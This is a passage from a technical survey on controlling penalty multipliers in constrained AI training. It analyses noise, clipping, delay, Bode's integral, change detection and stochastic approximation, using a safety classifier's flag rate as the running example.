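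Liu and colleagues tested this signal on a simulated problem of setting aside reserve power at the lowest cost. Solutions found with it met the reserve requirement at every evaluation, at a cost of 17.8. Those found with the signed violation had a cost of 5.45 but never came within the allowed tolerance.

Their method, Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning, replaces both signals with a residual, the gap between the stored multiplier and a target computed from the latest batch. They also tested the three signals on an artificial sequence in which a constraint was satisfied, then violated, then satisfied again. The accumulated penalty never came down with the positive part, but it did with the signed signal and the residual, and the residual then went to zero.

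### The algorithm step by step

Write $u_k$ for the stored multiplier and $e_k$ for the measured violation. A constant $\rho$ sets how strongly the target responds to the violation, and a fraction $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the stored multiplier moves. Each update has four steps:

1. Measure the violation $e_k$ on a fresh batch, with or without smoothing.
2. Compute the target $\lambda_k=\max(0,\;u_k+\rho\,e_k)$.
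3. Train the model with $\lambda_k$ as the penalty weight.
4. Move the stored multiplier part of the way to the target: $u_{k+1}=u_k+\beta\,(\lambda_k-u_k)$.

Setting $\beta=1$ gives an older method, the projected augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the stored multiplier with the target every time.

For the running example, take $\rho=1$ per percentage point, $\beta=0.1$ and a stored multiplier of 0.5:

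| Flags in 400 | Violation (points) | Penalty used in training | Stored multiplier afterwards | Ordinary update, gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.45 |

The last two columns agree until the final batch. They agree as long as the target stays positive, because the residual then equals $\rho e_k$ and the stored multiplier is an ordinary running total with gain $\beta\rho$. The penalty used in training adds the proportional term $\rho e_k to this total. The method is therefore a proportional-integral controller with $K_P=\rho$ and $K_I=\beta\rho$, except when the target is clipped at zero. The stored multiplier then shrinks by a fixed fraction, no matter how far below the limit the batch was.

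This gentler landing has a drawback. Liu and colleagues describe a "dead zone" in which the stored multiplier is zero and the violation is negative, so nothing changes. Negative noise therefore has no effect there, while positive noise can still raise the multiplier. When $u_k$ is small, an unlucky batch adds $\beta\rho e_k$, but a lucky one removes at most $\beta u_k$. The stored multiplier climbs until these increases and decreases balance.

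With $\rho=1$, $\beta=0.01$ and the true flag rate held 0.1 points below the limit, that balance is at about 0.59. An ordinary proportional-integral controller with the same gains, clipped in the usual way, would apply an average penalty of 0.24. If the flag rate instead responds to the average penalty, by one point per unit, the unneeded penalties are closer together, at about 0.23 for the residual and 0.17 for the ordinary controller.

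The method has three optional parts: a moving average of the violation, separate scaling of $\rho$ for each constraint, and a correction based on the smoothed trend of the residual.

### The noise floor and the clipping point

For the version without noise, Liu and colleagues prove that partial moves converge to the correct solution, so replacing the multiplier completely is unnecessary. With noise, they prove a bound on the average squared error over $T$ updates. The error combines the distance of the model's parameters $x_k$ from the solution $x^*$ with the residual $d_k=\lambda_k-u_k$, computed as if there were no noise. If $\sigma_1$ is the noise in a single sample and $B$ is the batch size, then with step sizes of $1/\sqrt T$,

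$$\frac1T\sum_{k<T}\mathrm{E}\bigl[\|x_k-x^*\|^2+\|d_k\|^2\bigr]\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{\rho\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt B}\right),$$

plus another term that fades as $T$ grows. The middle term does not depend on $T$. It is a noise floor. Liu and colleagues suggest lowering it with larger batches, filtering or other ways of reducing variance. A smaller $\rho$ would lower it too, but they keep $\rho$ well above zero so that the penalty still enforces the limit.

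The floor has this form because clipping biases the target. Let $a=u_k+\rho\times(\text{true violation})$ be the target before noise and clipping. If $a$ is far above zero, the errors from noise cancel on average, and only their mean square, of order $\rho^2\sigma_1^2/B$, remains in the bound. If $a$ is far below zero, clipping sets the target to zero with or without noise. If $a$ is close to zero, the errors do not cancel, and the bias is of the same order as the noise.

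The bias shrinks quickly with distance from the clipping point. In standard deviations of the noise in the target, it is 0.40 at that point, 0.083 one standard deviation away, 0.0085 at two and 0.0004 at three.

The improved floor of order $1/B$ formally requires every $a$ to stay a fixed distance from zero and the noise never to exceed half that distance. Normally distributed noise occasionally exceeds this limit, but judging by the figures above, a margin of two or three standard deviations seems to be enough in practice. In the running example with $\rho=1$, that means a multiplier of at least 1.4 to 2.1. A constraint that needs only a weak penalty lacks this margin, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their algorithm steers it away from the clipping point.

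Because the bound is on squared error, quadrupling the batch size lowers the guaranteed maximum distance from the solution by only 29% near the clipping point, compared with 50% away from it. Both distances are upper limits with unspecified constants, so the actual error may be smaller.

The proofs also assume a strongly convex objective (one that curves upward in every direction) and linear constraints, and neural networks satisfy neither assumption. The noisy bound counts only updates made while the parameters and multipliers are within a fixed distance of the solution.

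### What the high-noise tests measured

The most relevant experiments use small synthetic problems with 30 variables and 30 constraints. In the high-noise version, each update estimated the constraints from only four samples, with extra random error of standard deviation 0.25. The runs lasted 1,500 updates, and the results cover the last 150, averaged over ten random seeds. An iterate counts as reliable if its violation is below 0.05. For the convex quadratic problem:

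| Method | Average violation | Reliable iterates | Movement of stored multiplier per update | Movement of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Partial moves | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.0023 | 0.67 |
| Partial moves and filter | 0.030 | 74% | 0.0014 | 0.24 |
| Partial moves, filter and adaptive $\rho$ | 0.0058 | 96% | 0.0029 | 0.58 |

Moving the stored multiplier only a small fraction of the way to its target cut its movement by a factor of about 220, with almost no violation. Much of that drop comes from the rule itself, since it moves the multiplier less than a rule that goes all the way to the target.

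The model also trains on the target, which contains the latest noise in full. Under full replacement, the applied penalty becomes the next stored multiplier, so it also moved by about 0.51 per update. Under partial moves, the applied penalty is a nearly constant stored value plus the residual, which moved by 0.67. If the two kinds of movement are comparable, the applied penalty was no steadier than under full replacement. Partial moves keep noise out of the stored multiplier, but steadying the applied penalty requires a filter, larger batches or a smaller $\rho$.

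The filter steadied it, but average violation rose to 0.030 and the share of reliable iterates fell to 74%. On the linear problem the share fell further, from 100% to 54%, while on a mildly nonconvex problem it stayed at 100%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra violation to lag. Lag may contribute, but the results come from the last tenth of the run, when the true violation should have been changing slowly. Clipping bias is another possible explanation. Noise creates an unplanned safety margin, so filtering out the noise also removes the margin.

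The low-noise results are consistent with this. With batches of 32 and no added error, unfiltered partial moves gave a larger violation on the quadratic problem, 0.015 instead of 0.0001, and only 61% of iterates on the linear problem were reliable, compared with 100% under high noise. However, the low-noise runs were a third as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The high-noise table also omits the objective, which would show how much the extra caution reduced performance.

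### The larger tests

The reserve-power problem gives the fairest comparison with the ordinary update, because $\rho$ was 1, which gave both methods the same integral gain. At nearly the same cost, updates using partial moves met the tolerance in 73% of evaluations, while updates using the signed violation never met it. In a harder version with smaller batches, occasional spikes and a wider tolerance, the rates were 87% and 23%, respectively. The residual method also has a proportional term that the ordinary update lacks, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the residual.

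These results give more evidence against heavy filtering. The version with a filter and adaptive $\rho$ did slightly better than plain partial moves in the normal setting (76% against 73%) but worse in the harder one (73% against 87%). In a tuning sweep across both settings, the lightest filter tried, with a weight of 0.70 on new data, performed best.

On a nonconvex problem of setting prices and stock levels, the signed violation produced reliable results in 23 of 25 runs under normal noise and in none under the harder conditions. Partial moves produced reliable results in all 25 runs under both conditions. These runs used $\rho = 10$, which makes the residual method's response much stronger.

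The same difference in strength probably explains the result of the last test, also on synthetic data, in which a small neural network ranked search results while keeping the gap in exposure between two groups below 0.015. The signed update ended with a gap of 0.0183, barely better than the 0.0189 reached without any constraint, while partial moves reached 0.0144. But by the listed settings, the residual method's integral gain was 27 times as large as the signed update's. After 1,000 updates, the signed multiplier had reached only 1.36, compared with 15.8 for partial moves. Because the signed update was still far from the penalty it needed, its result is weak evidence of how it handles noise.

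### Resetting the multiplier to zero

Partial moves release an old penalty gradually, but a more drastic remedy is to drop it at once. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) introduced "dual restarts", which set the multiplier to zero whenever the constraint is satisfied. The restarts are meant to prevent the overshoot that a large accumulated penalty causes.

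The rule has a basis in game theory. The multiplier in the Lagrangian is chosen to make the penalty as large as possible, so the best value is zero when the constraint is satisfied and infinity when it is violated. Cooper's *Constrained Optimizer*, a documentation page for a constrained-training library, explains that software can apply only the zero in practice.

Restarts were designed to limit the share of active connections in a network, a quantity free of sampling noise, and they worked well for that. In the layer-by-layer test by Sohrabi and colleagues, the ordinary update overshot badly, while restarts left every layer between 0 and 1.2 points above the limit. Test accuracy with restarts was 85.3%, about midway between the results for the ordinary update and the team's own controller. The slight excess over the limit is expected from a rule that removes the whole penalty as soon as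 the model complies.

When the flag rate is estimated from a sample, a batch can appear compliant by chance. A model with a true flag rate of exactly 2% produces eight or fewer flags in 59% of 400-response batches. Each of those batches would erase the multiplier, so at a gain of 0.1 the penalty never has time to build up.

Suppose it takes an average multiplier of 2 to stop the model's flag rate from rising. With restarts, the flag rate rises until lucky batches are rare enough for the multiplier to average 2 between restarts. That happens at a flag rate of about 3.4%, where 7% of batches still trigger a restart. An ordinary running total would have held the flag rate at 2%. Unlike the other clipping errors, this one makes the model less safe, because a restart discards far more penalty after a lucky batch than an unlucky batch can add.

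The residual method avoids this for two reasons. With a stored multiplier of 2 and $\rho=1$, its target reaches zero only if a batch contains no flags, and the chance of that is 0.03% when the true rate is 2%. Even then, the stored multiplier loses only a fraction $\beta$ of its value.

Sohrabi and colleagues write that, besides noise, rounding errors can trigger a false reset, as can constraints that the model satisfies only briefly while its parameters are still changing. Restarts also worked poorly on their iris-classification task, where the software computed every violation exactly but the correct solution lay right on several of the limits.

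Cooper leaves restarts off by default and recommends keeping them off when constraints are estimated from samples. When multipliers are too noisy, its *FAQ* suggests measuring constraints over a full pass through the data, using larger batches, or applying variance-reduction methods that combine measurements across batches. Those methods suit constraints on a fixed dataset but are harder to apply to a flag rate, because the old measurements describe earlier versions of the model.

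## How strongly to react, and the limits no controller can pass

A controller that fully corrects every measured violation copies measurement noise into the model, while one that barely reacts lets drift build up. For a loop with a single variable, there is an exact formula for the best compromise.

### The best gain

Suppose each update corrects a fraction $g$ of the measured violation. Let $x_k$ be the distance, in percentage points, between the true flag rate and the rate the controller aims for. The measurement noise $n_k$ has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and drift $w_k$ is an independent random step with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Then

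$$x_{k+1}=x_k-g\,(x_k+n_k)+w_k=(1-g)\,x_k-g\,n_k+w_k .$$

Two loops from earlier sections have this form. An integral controller gives $g=K_I$ if each unit of multiplier lowers the flag rate by one point before the next measurement. In the frictionless model, a proportional-only controller gives $g=rK_P$. The running example's gain of 0.1 per point and the frictionless model's $K_P=1$ with $r=0.1$ both give $g=0.1$.

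The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance $V$ of the true rate has settled, it is the same before and after an update, which means $V=(1-g)^2V+g^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_w^2$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{g^2\sigma_n^2+\sigma_w^2}{g(2-g)},\qquad 0<g<2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain. With $\rho=\sigma_w^2/\sigma_n^2$, it solves

$$g^2+\rho\,g-\rho=0 .$$

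If drift is a tenth of the noise, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the best gain $g$ is about 0.095. When drift is small, the best gain is roughly $\sigma_w/\sigma_n$, so a developer who halves the noise should react about twice as strongly.

With $\sigma_n=0.7$ points and $\sigma_w=0.07$, the true rate has a standard deviation of 0.23 points at the best gain. At $g=1$ the standard deviation is 0.70 points, and the variance is almost ten times as large, because each update replaces the old violation with the latest measurement error.

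The developer doesn't need to know the drift precisely, because a gain half or twice the best value raises the standard deviation by only about 13%. This tolerance matters because a drift of 0.07 is too small to detect in the difference between two successive measurements, which has a noise of 0.99 points.

### The link to the Kalman filter

The same equation appears in the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate and moves it a fraction $K$ of the way towards each new measurement. This fraction, called the Kalman gain, is the variance of the prediction error divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement noise. For a quantity that moves in independent random steps, $K$ settles at the solution of $K^2+\rho K-\rho=0$, which is also the best $g$.

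The two agree because the best correction cancels the best available estimate of the violation. If the noise and drift are normally distributed and the developer knows their sizes, no controller can have a lower variance than this rule. Adding a filter in front of it can only make it worse, because a loop with a gain of 0.095 already averages over many measurements.

A Kalman filter also starts with a larger gain if its first estimate is uncertain. Suppose the developer's initial estimate of the flag rate has a standard deviation of one point. The best gains for the first four updates are then 0.67, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.23, and they keep falling towards 0.095. A controller can therefore react quickly early in a run and slowly later without giving up anything.

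All of this depends on drift coming in small random steps. If the flag rate suddenly jumps by two points, a controller with a gain of 0.095 takes about seven updates to remove half of the excess, while full correction removes all of it at the next update. Steady drift of 0.05 points per update leaves a permanent violation of $0.05/g$, which is 0.53 points at a gain of 0.095. A further integral term can remove this offset.

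### From variation to a safety margin

If the controller aims exactly at the limit, the true flag rate is above the limit half of the time. To stay below it more often, the developer has to aim lower. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 95% of the time, so that is the margin needed for 95% compliance:

| Gain $g$ | Variation in the true rate (points) | Margin for 95% (points) | Rate to aim for under a 2% limit |
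|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.18% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.59% |
| 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.63% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 1.57% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 1.32% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.84% |

A controller that reacts too strongly has to hold the model below half the permitted rate, and the extra penalty probably lowers reward or makes the model refuse more legitimate requests.

The larger margins are somewhat too high because a lower flag rate is also less noisy. Allowing for this reduces the margin at $g=1$ to roughly 0.9 points, and the margin at the best gain only to 0.36. The 95% refers to updates, so a developer who simply releases the last version of the model has a one in twenty chance of exceeding the limit. A large test of the finished model can reduce that risk.

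Larger batches shrink the margin slowly. At the best gain, the standard deviation of the true rate is close to $\sqrt{\sigma_n\sigma_w}$. The margin is 0.37 with 400 responses per update, 0.27 with 1,600, and 0.20 with 6,400. Even a perfect measurement would leave a margin of 0.12, because the rate drifts between updates.

Measuring more often helps even less if the total number of responses stays the same. Suppose the developer splits each batch of 400 into four batches of 100 and updates the penalty after each one. The noise doubles to 1.4 points, the drift between updates halves to 0.035, and the best possible margin falls from 0.373 to 0.366. In *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, Mohtadi similarly concludes that, for sampled control systems in general, faster sampling improves performance very little above some frequency.

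### What delay does to stability

Without delay, the loop is stable for any gain below 2. Now suppose each correction uses a measurement that is $\tau$ updates old:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-g\,(x_{k-\tau}+n_{k-\tau})+w_k .$$

With $\tau=1$, $g=1$ and no noise or drift, a violation of one point produces the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, which repeats forever. When the violation reaches zero, the controller is still correcting the one-point violation from the previous update.

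The largest stable gain follows from asking when a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose the violation swings with an amplitude of one point and moves through $\theta$ radians of its cycle per update. Its change from one update to the next is a wave of size $2\sin(\theta/2)$, and the correction is a wave of size $g$, so $g=2\sin(\theta/2)$. The two waves also have to line up in time. The change happens on average half an update after the latest value, which makes the correction $\tau+\tfrac12$ updates late, and the waves match when this is a quarter of a cycle. That gives $\theta=\pi/(2\tau+1)$, and the loop is stable only if

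$$0<g<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\tau+1)}\right).$$

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the same condition in an equivalent form with a cosine, credits it to Levin and Kuruklis, and extends the analysis to pairs of coupled variables. The limit tightens quickly as delay grows:

| Delay $\tau$ (updates) | Largest stable gain | Length of a swing at that gain (updates) | Smallest possible 95% margin (points) |
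|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 82 | 0.64 |

A gain of 0.095, the best without delay, becomes unstable at a delay of 17 updates.

The last column applies to any controller with the same noise and drift as before. Each update of delay adds $\sigma_w^2$ to the smallest possible variance, because no controller can correct drift before it shows up in a measurement. To reach these margins, a controller has to keep track of past corrections whose effects have not yet shown up in the measurements. The simple rule does not do this. With a delay of five updates, it needs a margin of 0.48 points at $g=0.095$ and 0.84 at $g=0.2$. Without delay, it needed 0.43 at $g=0.2$.

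A filter's lag destabilizes a loop less than a pure delay of the same length, because a moving average responds to each new measurement immediately, if only slightly. With smoothing of 0.95, which lags by 19 updates, this loop is stable at every gain below 78, whereas a pure delay of 19 updates limits the gain to 0.08. The smoothed loop can still settle slowly, since its swings may shrink by only 2.5% per update.

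### Where delay comes from in training

Some of the delay comes from how large models are trained. In asynchronous pipeline training, different machines hold different layers and work on several batches at once. With a delay of $\tau$, each step applies a gradient computed from the parameters as they were $\tau$ updates earlier (*Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, 2026).

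*At Stability's Edge* (2019) derives the stability limit above for asynchronous training of neural networks, with the step size times the curvature of the loss in place of $g$. *PipeMare* (2019), a method for asynchronous pipelines, proves that the first oscillation to become unstable gets slower as delay increases. The lengthening swings in the table are an example of this.

Safety measurements can add further delays. If one group of machines generates responses while another trains the model, the responses come from an earlier version of the model. Human labels may take hours or days to arrive. If a developer measures the flag rate only every ten updates and uses the result until the next measurement, that result is on average four to five updates old. Long robot episodes also cause delays. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the costs in a completed episode were on average about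 four updates old.

A delay does little harm while the model is moving steadily in one direction. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* shows that delayed training follows almost the same path as ordinary training if the steps stay roughly constant and the gradient is much larger than its noise. These conditions don't hold when a controller is keeping a model at a limit, because the corrections keep changing direction and are often smaller than the noise. A developer who tunes the gain while the flag rate is still falling towards the limit may therefore not notice that the loop is unstable until the rate reaches the limit.

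### Bode's integral

The results so far hold for particular loops, but in the 1940s Hendrik Bode found a limit that applies to every linear feedback loop. It constrains the sensitivity function $S$, whose magnitude at each cycle length is the size of a fluctuation with control divided by its size without control. The controller halves fluctuations where $|S|=0.5$ and doubles them where $|S|=2$.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give a direct proof of the version for systems that update in steps:

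$$\int_0^{2\pi}\ln\bigl|S(e^{i\omega})\bigr|\,d\omega=2\pi\sum_i\ln|p_i| .$$

The $p_i$ are the unstable poles, the factors by which deviations multiply at each step if nobody controls the system. If there are none, the right side is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies (negative logarithms) requires an equal amount of amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

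For the one-variable loop without delay, $S=(z-1)/(z-1+g)$. Here are its values for two gains, together with those for a loop with a delay of five updates:

| Updates per cycle | $g=0.095$, no delay | $g=1$, no delay | $g=0.2$, delay of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

At a gain of 0.095, the controller reduces cycles longer than about 20 updates and amplifies shorter ones by at most 5%. The amplification is this small because it is spread over a wide range of frequencies. Full correction suppresses slow drift much better but doubles the fastest fluctuations. With the delay, the amplification is concentrated around cycles of 24 updates, which the controller makes nearly four times larger.

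$S$ describes how the loop affects drift, and the complementary sensitivity $T = 1 - S$ describes how it affects measurement noise. Where $S$ is close to 0, $T$ is close to 1, so a loop that removes slow drift almost completely also copies slow measurement errors almost completely into the true flag rate. Gradual changes in a classifier's error rates during training cause errors of this kind, and no choice of gain can keep them out of the true flag rate without also letting through real drift of the same speed.

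The limit is stricter for unstable systems. Emami-Naeini and de Roover calculate the integral for a magnetic levitation system in which uncontrolled deviations multiply by 1.22 per step. The average amplification across frequencies (the geometric mean of $|S|$) is 1.22 instead of 1. If unsafe behaviour in a language model reinforced itself, so that violations grew by 5% per update without a penalty, the average amplification would be at least 1.05.

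They also prove a version for several variables, in which the integral limits the determinant of a matrix of sensitivities. A controller can therefore shift some of the amplification from one variable to another. In training that limits both harmful help and refusals, as in Han's experiments, steadying one rate could make the other less steady.

*Gunter Stein's Bode Lecture* (2003) notes that control engineers long paid less attention to Bode's results than signal-processing engineers gave to Shannon's limit on communication. For AI training, Bode's integral is best treated as an approximation, because it assumes a linear loop with constant gains that runs indefinitely and a controller whose corrections affect only later measurements. Training satisfies the last assumption, but the multiplier's floor at zero makes the loop nonlinear, and the model's response changes as it learns. The theorem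 also doesn't cover a controller that starts with a high gain and lowers it, as the Kalman filter does.

The approximation should be reasonable for small fluctuations late in a run, when the multiplier stays well above zero and the model changes slowly. Even then, a run of 3,000 updates contains no complete cycle longer than 3,000 updates, so some of the suppression included in the integral may have no practical value.

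### How soon anyone can notice a change

A steady gain of 0.095 suits small random drift but is too slow for a sudden jump. The controller can keep the gain low and switch to a stronger response when the flag rate has clearly changed. But detecting a change takes data, and the theory of quickest detection gives the minimum amount.

E. S. Page proposed the standard rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. Suppose responses have a flag rate of 2% before the change and 4% afterwards. Each response adds to a running score the logarithm of how much likelier it is at 4% than at 2%. A flagged response adds $\ln(0.04/0.02)=0.693$, and an unflagged one adds $\ln(0.96/0.98)=-0.021$. The score never falls below zero, and the rule raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $b$:

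$$W_{n+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;W_n+\ln\tfrac{f_1(X_{n+1})}{f_0(X_{n+1})}\bigr).$$

At a 2% flag rate, the score falls by 2.5 per batch of 400 on average, so it stays near zero. At 4%, it rises by 3.2 per batch.

Gary Lorden later derived a lower bound on the delay of any detection rule. If false alarms may occur on average once in $\gamma$ responses, the worst-case average delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},\qquad D=\sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} .$$

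$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount each response adds to the score after the change. For a rise from 2% to 4%, $D$ is 0.0079. With one false alarm per million responses, the bound is $13.8/0.0079\approx1{,}740$ responses, or 4.4 batches. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion.

The bound is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. It treats each response as a separate chance of a false alarm, but the score barely changes from one response to the next, so there are fewer independent chances and the threshold can be lower. Allowing for this gives a minimum of about 1,000 responses, or two and a half batches. The same correction matters for other rises from 2%:

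| New flag rate | Lorden's formula (batches of 400) | With the correction (batches of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 58 | 23 |
| 3% | 16 | 7 |
| 4% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A rise to 10% is obvious within one batch, but a rise to 2.5% takes more than 20 updates to notice, and no algorithm can avoid this delay without more false alarms. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, allowing 100 times as many false alarms only reduces Lorden's figure for a rise to 4% from 4.4 batches to 2.9.

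A rule that uses only the latest batch is slower than CUSUM. *Quickest Change Detection* credits this approach to Walter Shewhart. To keep false alarms to one in 2,500 batches (a million responses), the rule can raise an alarm only when a batch has at least 20 flags. At a true rate of 4%, only about 18% of batches have that many, so the average wait is more than five batches, roughly twice as long as with CUSUM.

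In a training run of fixed length, the chance of any false alarm may matter more than the rate of false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound on detection delay for this case. For a run of 1,000 updates with 400 responses each, a 5% chance of any false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the deadline for detection, the leading terms of the bound give a minimum delay of about 780 responses, or two batches. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

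### Detection in practice

Real detectors can take much longer than the minimum delay. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied Lorden's bound to language models that start making things up mid-response. Each token (a word or part of a word) came with 33 measurements, such as the probability the model gave it. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations they caught, and they caught fewer than a third. The average hallucinated passage was about 11 tokens long, so alarms often came when the passage was nearly over or had already ended.

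Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which used only about 22% of the information in the measurements, and finds that rescaling the score does not help. But the bound may be too optimistic. Itkin calculated it by assuming that the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and a CUSUM detector built on the same assumption took 41 tokens.

A count of flagged responses is much simpler than 33 measurements per token, so CUSUM should come closer to the bound on a flag rate. The main difficulty in training is that the flag rates before and after the change are unknown. *Quickest Change Detection* describes rules that try many possible new rates at once and have the same delay to a first approximation, but they still require the old rate, which drifts during training. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for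 changes in how each observation depends on the ones before it. This fits a control loop better, though it requires a model of normal behaviour.

The controller can also hide the change. If a shift in the reward pushes the flag rate up while the multiplier pushes it back down, the rate may never stay at 4% long enough to trigger an alarm. The change then shows up as a multiplier that stays higher than before, so a developer should monitor both the multiplier and the flag rate.

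An alarm does not identify its cause. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms that monitor safety classifiers' outputs by switching from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The paper acknowledges that these alarms respond to the mix of prompts as well as their wording, and do not show that the classifier has become less accurate. In a training loop, a controller that reacts strongly to every alarm could raise the penalty because of an unusual set of prompts.

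Lorden's bound applies to decisive steps such as pausing a run, returning to an earlier version of the model or switching to a higher gain. A developer who wants to take such a step within one batch of a rise from 2% to 4% has to accept frequent false alarms or sample more responses. The bound does not apply directly to a controller that makes a small correction at every update, since such a controller never decides whether a change has happened.

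### How much unknown behaviour feedback can handle

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows roughly how the system behaves. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what feedback can do when the system's behaviour is completely unknown. They studied

$$y_{t+1}=f(y_t)+u_t+w_{t+1},$$

where $y_t$ is the measured output, $u_t$ is the correction, $w_t$ is bounded noise and $f$ is an unknown function. Their measure of uncertainty, $L$, is roughly the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify the difference between two distant outputs. The controller may use every past measurement in any way at all.

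They proved that a controller capable of stabilising every such system exists if and only if

$$L<\tfrac32+\sqrt2\approx2.91 .$$

Above this value, for every possible controller there is some function $f$ that makes the output grow without bound.

Below this limit, a fairly simple controller works. It finds the past output closest to the current one and predicts that the system will behave as it did then. If the two are close enough, it steers the output to the desired value. Otherwise, it steers towards the middle of the range of past outputs, where future outputs are most likely to be close to a past one. The limit exists because each new output may land far from all the earlier ones, and when $L$ is too large, the resulting errors grow faster than the controller can learn from them.

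Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys related results. If the next output depends on the last two outputs instead of one, control becomes impossible once $L$ reaches about 1.8, according to the survey's formula. In another case, the developer knows the shape of $f$ but not its scale, and $f$ grows like $y^b$. Feedback can stabilise this system exactly when $b<4$. Without noise, control would be trivial for any $b$, but noise leaves small errors in the estimated scale, which the system magnifies at each step.

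Stooke and colleagues suggest Xie and Guo's work as a starting point for a theory of constrained training, but the theorem applies only loosely to flag rates. In the theorem, instability means an output that grows without bound, and a flag rate cannot exceed 100%. Xie and Guo point out that $L$ is zero for any bounded function, which guarantees stability. A flag rate that swings between 0% and 100% is therefore stable by their definition, although a developer would consider it a complete failure. Average episode cost is also bounded if episodes have a fixed length and the cost per step is limited.

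The theorem also assumes that the correction can be as large as necessary and that its effect is known. A multiplier meets neither assumption, because its effect depends on the model and may disappear, as it did in Han's runs with GRPO. Training is therefore harder than Xie and Guo's problem in these two respects, though easier in one other. In the one-variable loop, $f(y)=y$ and $L$ is 1, well below the limit. Methods like PPO that restrict how far the model can move in one update probably keep $L$ well below the limit in ordinary training too.

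Guo's result on measurement intervals may be more useful. It concerns a system that changes continuously while the controller measures it only at intervals of $h$. If $L$ now limits how fast deviations can grow, a stabilising controller exists when $Lh<\ln4$, and none exists when $Lh>7.53$. Control is therefore possible if an uncontrolled deviation can grow less than fourfold between measurements, and impossible if it can grow more than about 1,900-fold. The survey leaves the range between these limits open. For a flag rate, the fourfold figure is a reasonable rule of thumb. If unsafe behaviour could double every ten updates, the developer should measure it at least every 20.

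## When noisy updates settle: results from stochastic approximation

With a fixed gain, every new measurement error moves the model a little, so the flag rate keeps fluctuating. If the gain shrinks at a suitable pace during training, these fluctuations shrink toward zero. Stochastic approximation, the theory of iterative updates that use noisy estimates in place of exact values, gives the conditions for a suitable pace.

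The theory began in 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro asked how to solve $F(x)=0$ if every measurement of $F$ contains a random error. Their update is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+s_k\,\bigl(F(x_k)+n_k\bigr),$$

where $s_k$ is the step size at update $k$ and $n_k$ is the noise. The ordinary multiplier update has this form, with the true violation as $F$ and the gain $K_I$ as the step size.

In the one-variable loop, each update corrects a fraction $g$ of the measured violation. Without drift, if $g = 1/k$ at update $k$, the remaining error is the average of all the measurement errors so far, so its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. With $\sigma$ at 0.7 percentage points, that is 0.07 points after 100 updates and 0.007 after 10,000. If $g$ stays fixed at 0.1, the standard deviation levels off at 0.16 points.

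### Conditions on the steps and the noise

The classical theorem requires

$$\sum_k s_k=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k s_k^2<\infty .$$

The first condition lets the updates travel any distance. Steps of $1/k^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so updates that start too far from the solution would stop short of it. The second condition limits the noise. If the errors are independent, the total noise that the updates add has variance $\sigma^2\sum s_k^2$, and when that sum is finite, the variance of the noise still to come shrinks to zero. Steps of $1/k$ or $1/k^{0.75}$ satisfy both conditions. Steps of $1/\sqrt{k}$ shrink too slowly for the second, and constant steps also fail it.

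The noise must also have zero mean given everything that has happened in the run so far, though its size may depend on that history (measurements are noisier at a flag rate of 4% than at 2%). Fresh responses to fresh prompts meet this condition, but a fixed set of prompts, old samples or a biased classifier would break it.

### Why the noisy path follows a differential equation

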